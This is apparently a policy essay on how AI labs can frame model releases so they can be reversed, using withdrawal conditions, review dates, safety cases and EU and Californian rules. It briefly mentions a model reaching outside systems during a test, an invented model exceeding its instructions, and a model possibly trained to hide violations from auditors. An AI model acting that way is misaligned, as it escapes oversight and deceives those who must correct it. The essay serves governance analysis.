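| Promise | Kind | What happened | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: GPT-4o stays for paying users, depending on demand | Benefit | Kept for six months | Running an old model for a small group, with lawsuits over it |
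| OpenAI, August 2026: Astra will eventually come out | Benefit | Kept within weeks | Little, since the release also brought in revenue |
| OpenAI: models must meet its safety standards before release | Restraint | GPT-6.1 cancelled | A delay of a few weeks |
| Anthropic, 2023: training pauses if safeguards fall behind | Restraint | Dropped in 2026 | Possibly its place among the leading labs |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Restraint | Kept | Government business and a public fight with the president |

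How much keeping a promise would hurt the company's business predicts most of these outcomes better than the kind of promise does. OpenAI kept the promises that cost it little or made it money, and ended its support for GPT-4o when few people still used it. Anthropic abandoned the promise that might have stopped it from competing with other labs. Its refusal to the Pentagon is the exception. Anthropic may have kept that restriction because it named particular uses, so any breach would have been obvious, and because the company could honour it without slowing down its research. Its staff and many customers also supported the restriction, and they could have hurt the company if it had backed down.

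People who lose a promised benefit can respond more easily than people who lose a promised protection. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o could cancel their subscriptions. Anthropic's dropped pause commitment was more like the missed climate targets, because nobody lost a service, and the danger it was meant to prevent might fall on people who had never bought anything from the company. This difference would make promises of benefit harder to break even if executives didn't care about consistency, and it gives a lab more reason to fear withdrawing a model than loosening its own rules.

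There are too few cases to isolate the effect of the reasons labs gave for launching their models. The models differed in revenue, in the number of people who relied on them, in legal exposure and in the strength of the evidence of harm. Even if each of those four factors were simply high or low, there would be 16 combinations, more than the number of cases. The labs also chose which reasons to give partly with these factors in mind. The two removals of GPT-4o are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but they were six months apart, and usage, the available substitutes and the lawsuits had all changed in between.

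## How a lab could explain a release and keep it reversible

OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025, and part of the anger that followed came from the lack of notice and choice. A lab can address those complaints before it launches a model. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to tell customers, in contracts and in public, that they might restrict or withdraw a model, and to require customers to keep a fallback, especially in critical industries.

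### Between full access and shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction, ranging from blocking a single user to shutting the model down. The many smaller steps in between include keeping a model open only to approved customers, stopping it from using outside tools, and selling a narrower version built for one task. In one of their scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit, and customers use the extra capacity to run autonomous agents, some of which help to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved users such as emergency services, without having to take back anything it said at launch.

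A full shutdown is much harder. It breaks products that customers have built on the model, which damages the lab's reputation. The lab loses revenue, some customers move to rivals, and others may sue if their contracts don't allow the lab to withdraw the model. Most of these losses belong in V, the value lost along with the product, and they grow as more customers come to rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it generated false information. Hardly anyone depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be slower to act once a model is part of many other products.

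Preparing customers lowers several of these costs. A contract can state that the lab may restrict the model in an emergency, and can specify refunds. Many service contracts guarantee that a product will be available for a minimum share of the time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an exception for emergencies, because a lab that faces penalties for downtime might restore a dangerous model too soon. Customers can fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to keep AI out of some uses, such as launching nuclear weapons, than to rely on a fallback.

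Labs have since adopted much of the internal part of this advice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that labs' policies share. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets recent AI laws. The framework describes a plan for detecting safety incidents, investigating them and containing the damage. It doesn't mention warning customers or arranging fallbacks, though OpenAI's contracts may cover both. Anthropic built a kind of fallback into Fable, which passes some risky requests to a weaker model.

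### What a reversible justification contains

Even if a lab warns customers that a model can be withdrawn, they may not know what would lead the lab to withdraw it. The lab could settle that in the launch justification by including a narrow claim, the evidence for it, a withdrawal condition, a review date, a decision-maker who did not approve the launch, and a fallback for users.

The lab should justify the release with a claim about a particular use. If it says "This model repairs routine software faults faster than our last one," it can turn out to be wrong without discrediting its whole purpose, but if it says "everyone deserves this model," any restriction looks like a broken promise. The lab should also state the limits of its evidence so that it has less to explain if problems appear, like the agency in the insulin pump example.

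O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a withdrawal condition for a model that might help people make biological weapons. If someone uses the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps access open only for safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous model. They add an earlier trigger, which is someone using similar abilities of the model to design a harmless organism. A lab needs the earlier trigger because someone who has a dangerous design may share it before the lab can respond.

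Software can apply some conditions without waiting for a person. In another of their scenarios, once customers mark more than 3% of the model's answers as unsatisfactory, it shuts down for most of them. With an automatic limit, executives can't argue against the shutdown, but a false alarm cuts customers off needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore set a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

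A review date helps because products tend to stay on sale until someone proposes removing them. It reverses that default if the release lapses on that date unless someone renews it. The date has to be early, because at the pace of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, a review after six months would come too late for most leading models.

The experiments on fixed rules and new decision-makers suggest that someone who did not approve a launch should decide whether to reverse it. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, however, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who approved a launch would therefore probably also decide whether to reverse it.

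In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes and conflicts of interest. These assessors may well find problems that staff miss, but evaluating a model doesn't in itself give them the power to withdraw it.

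A lab could also give more of its staff the power to shut down a model. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord. In one of their scenarios, the leader of a security team uses authority granted by the company's plan to shut down a misbehaving model early in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep.

### Reasons that the law requires

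Developers who follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already have to write down some of this. The code, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the code's safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice.

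Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and explain how the developer decided to go ahead. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

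Such a list is close to a set of withdrawal conditions, but if one of the conditions occurs, the developer only has to reassess the risks and update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". It must do the same if a serious incident undermines the justification, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, or if new tests suggest the earlier ones were misleading. If the developer itself judges the risks unacceptable, it has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

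The code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. It makes exceptions for a model that has not changed, one that a stronger model will follow within a month, and one that meets the code's test for being as safe as an earlier model. OpenAI's framework is slightly looser because it exempts models whose abilities have not "materially" changed, while the code's exemption for unchanged models omits that word.

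In its framework, OpenAI promises to document both a justification for accepting a model's risks and the conditions under which that justification may no longer hold, but it doesn't promise to publish them. Under the code, developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish summaries only "as necessary". Reports that the public can't read may therefore contain some of the withdrawal conditions missing from the autumn 2026 launch documents. If Bobocel and Meyer are right, writing a long defence of a launch, even in private, could strengthen the writers' commitment to it, though having to list what would defeat the argument may partly counteract that.

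Developers who sign the code also recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This might encourage them to be frank with European regulators, but it would not stop a plaintiff in California from quoting the report if it became public.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by recalling models, since 2 August 2026.

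California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that covers the model's intended uses and summarises their risk assessments.

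SB 53 does not require a company to explain why it released a model or what would make it withdraw one. But a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a written justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

A lab that wanted to go further could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53.

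### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a longer and more systematic justification. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For example, the claim that a programming model is safe to sell might depend on the claims that it rarely exceeds its instructions, that monitors catch it when it does, and that staff can stop it in time. If tests later show that the monitors miss most violations, anyone reading the safety case can see that the main claim is no longer supported. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have written safety cases for decades.

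OpenAI moved towards safety cases in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which covered training runs but not releases, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company introduced safety cases and began requiring one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The same announcement, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), described a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That ability is useful, but it reveals little about how readily OpenAI would withdraw a product that customers pay for.

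Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. The truck-valve experiment supports her concern, since people who liked the product at the start judged its poor results too favorably.

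The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the fleet only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed a decades-old danger that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

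This fits Leveson's objection, but Haddon-Cave also found much carelessness. BAE had left open about 40% of the hazards on its list. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general, and Haddon-Cave recommended improving rather than abolishing them.

Supporters of safety cases reply that the writer should also list what would defeat the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University, developed a method in which engineers gain confidence in a claim only by ruling out specific reasons to doubt it. For the Nimrod, the list might have included "leaking fuel can reach a hot surface", and someone would then have had to inspect the pipes.

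The reply is a good one if the list includes the right doubts. People who believe an aircraft is safe anyway may never think of the pipe. A list written by a model's developers could also be as weak as the stopping rules that executives wrote for themselves, so outsiders should be able to add to it. OpenAI's embedded assessors would be well placed to do so.

### An invented launch statement, rewritten

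Suppose a lab is about to release a model called Mason that repairs companies' software without supervision. The draft announcement reads: "Mason is our safest model yet. Every company deserves an engineer who never sleeps, and we are proud to offer one to everybody." No finding would clearly contradict the first sentence, and the second would make any restriction awkward. An announcement that keeps the release reversible might read as follows.

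| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Mason repairs routine faults in business software faster than our previous model. We do not recommend it for hospitals or power grids. |
| Evidence | In 20,000 test tasks, Mason exceeded its instructions four times and did no damage. The test was too small to rule out rare, serious failures. |
| Withdrawal conditions | Outside auditors will check 10,000 randomly chosen tasks a week. If they find eight or more violations, a person will have to approve every change Mason makes. If the next audit also finds eight or more, or if Mason ever breaks into a system that its user does not control, we will move all customers to the previous model. We may also act on dangers not listed here. |
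| Review date | The release ends after 60 days unless the committee named below renews it. |
| Decision-maker | A safety committee whose members took no part in approving the launch |
| Fallback | The previous model will stay available for a year, and customers can have a refund if we withdraw Mason. |

The limit of eight balances false alarms against missed problems. At the rate in the launch test, auditors would expect two violations a week and would find eight or more by chance in about 0.1% of weeks, or roughly once in 17 years. If the true rate rose to one violation per 1,000 tasks, they would expect ten a week and have a 78% chance of finding at least eight in the first week. A limit of four would catch problems sooner but would cause a false alarm about every seven weeks.

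In the fifth week, the auditors find 11 violations. The sales director points out that six came from one customer who writes unusually vague instructions, and argues that the real figure is five. Under the draft announcement, that argument might well succeed, because there would be no agreed limit and someone could add that Mason had behaved properly in 99.9% of tasks. Under the rewritten statement, the audit covers all customers, so the committee acts that day to require human approval for every change. It can consider the sales director's point afterwards.

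The next audit finds nine violations, and the lab moves its customers to the previous model. It can announce, "We said at launch that we would do this if two audits in a row found eight or more violations. They found 11 and nine." The lab would be citing new information with outside support, like the president who escaped the penalty in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

The rewritten statement lowers R in the rule H > V + R, because withdrawing Mason would contradict almost nothing the lab said. The fallback would probably lower V as well, since some customers would keep paying for the older model.

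The condition also discourages a lab from doing nothing, because a lab that ignored its own limit would publicly contradict itself, and critics could use the launch statement to press for a safety rollback. Suppose that the lab would lose 80 units of business by withdrawing Mason, plus a reversal cost of 3, and would lose 10 units by ignoring the limit. The lab then withdraws Mason whenever H + 10 is more than 83, so avoiding 74 units of harm is enough. Without the condition, it would take 84. This works only if people notice when a lab ignores its limit. Hardly anyone noticed when companies missed their climate targets, so the auditors should publish their counts. If the limit is set too low, however, a lab might withdraw a useful model over a minor problem just to keep its word.

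The statement needs its sentence about unlisted dangers because the numerical limits don't cover every danger. Suppose researchers discover that criminals are using Mason to write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Neither limit applies, because Mason has followed its instructions perfectly. Without that sentence, the sales director could argue that the lab had told customers exactly when it would withdraw the model and that this wasn't one of those times. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that staff be able to act even when no threshold has been crossed.

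### Vague conditions and changing ones

Mason's conditions are precise because its violations are fairly common and easy to count. Disasters such as engineered pandemics are too rare and too harmful for a lab to wait and count them, so it has to rely on warning signs, such as tests of what a model could help a criminal do, and experts may disagree about what the results mean. OpenAI's framework says that deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That flexibility can favour caution, and OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But the flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company has broken its own rule.

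A precise metric can still measure the wrong thing, as Facebook's score for meaningful social interactions did. Mason's developers could reduce the number of violations auditors find by training the model, perhaps unintentionally, to hide them. A lab should therefore combine numerical limits with a committee that can act on other evidence.

Labs can also change their conditions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI was adding protections, whereas Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. Fixing the rules permanently would be a mistake, because early tests are often poor. SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes to a framework, which makes the changes visible but does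 not prevent them.

A lab could restrain itself more by fixing the conditions for each model at launch. It could tighten them at any time but would need the separate committee's consent to loosen them. A determined board could still replace the committee, but it would have to do so while people were watching a particular model.

### Customers who prefer certainty

Some companies will hesitate to build on a model that might be withdrawn after 60 days. They already run that risk, as the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but a lab that mentions the risk may lose sales to one that doesn't. Other companies, such as banks that must plan for failures, might prefer a supplier that guarantees a fallback. The overall effect on sales is uncertain and could easily be negative.

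If it is, labs may be unwilling to make their launches reversible even when society as a whole would benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rewritten statement costs the lab 10 units in sales and that there is a 5% chance Mason has a serious flaw. If it does, the prepared withdrawal saves the lab 60 units in legal claims and spares other people 300 units of harm. The lab's expected saving is 3 units, so it has no commercial reason to give up 10. The expected benefit to everyone, including the lab, is 18 units, which is more than the 10 units in lost sales.

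A legal requirement for all frontier labs would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, because no lab could win customers by staying silent. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest an arrangement used in shipping, in which companies pool their largest losses. A similar fund could compensate a lab that has to withdraw a model, though its rules would have to keep careless labs from relying on careful ones to cover their losses.

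### Wording that loosens in both directions

Wording that helps a lab withdraw a model can also help it abandon a safeguard. For example, "We will adjust our approach as we learn more" could justify either. This is a real danger because Levy and colleagues' experiment suggests that broken promises of restraint may already attract less criticism.

The lab can reduce this danger by making restrictions easy to impose and hard to lift. Mason's committee could restrict the model the same day but would need a new audit and a published explanation before restoring full access. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend "an extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. Their options include a ban on redeployment until independent reviewers approve.

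Such a rule can also do harm by keeping a useful model off the market. If Mason repairs security flaws, each week of needless restriction leaves some of them open to attackers. The lab should therefore reserve the strictest rules for severe dangers and let the committee lift minor restrictions quickly. The lab should also state its most important promises of restraint separately from its reasons for the launch, and as specifically as Anthropic did when it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.
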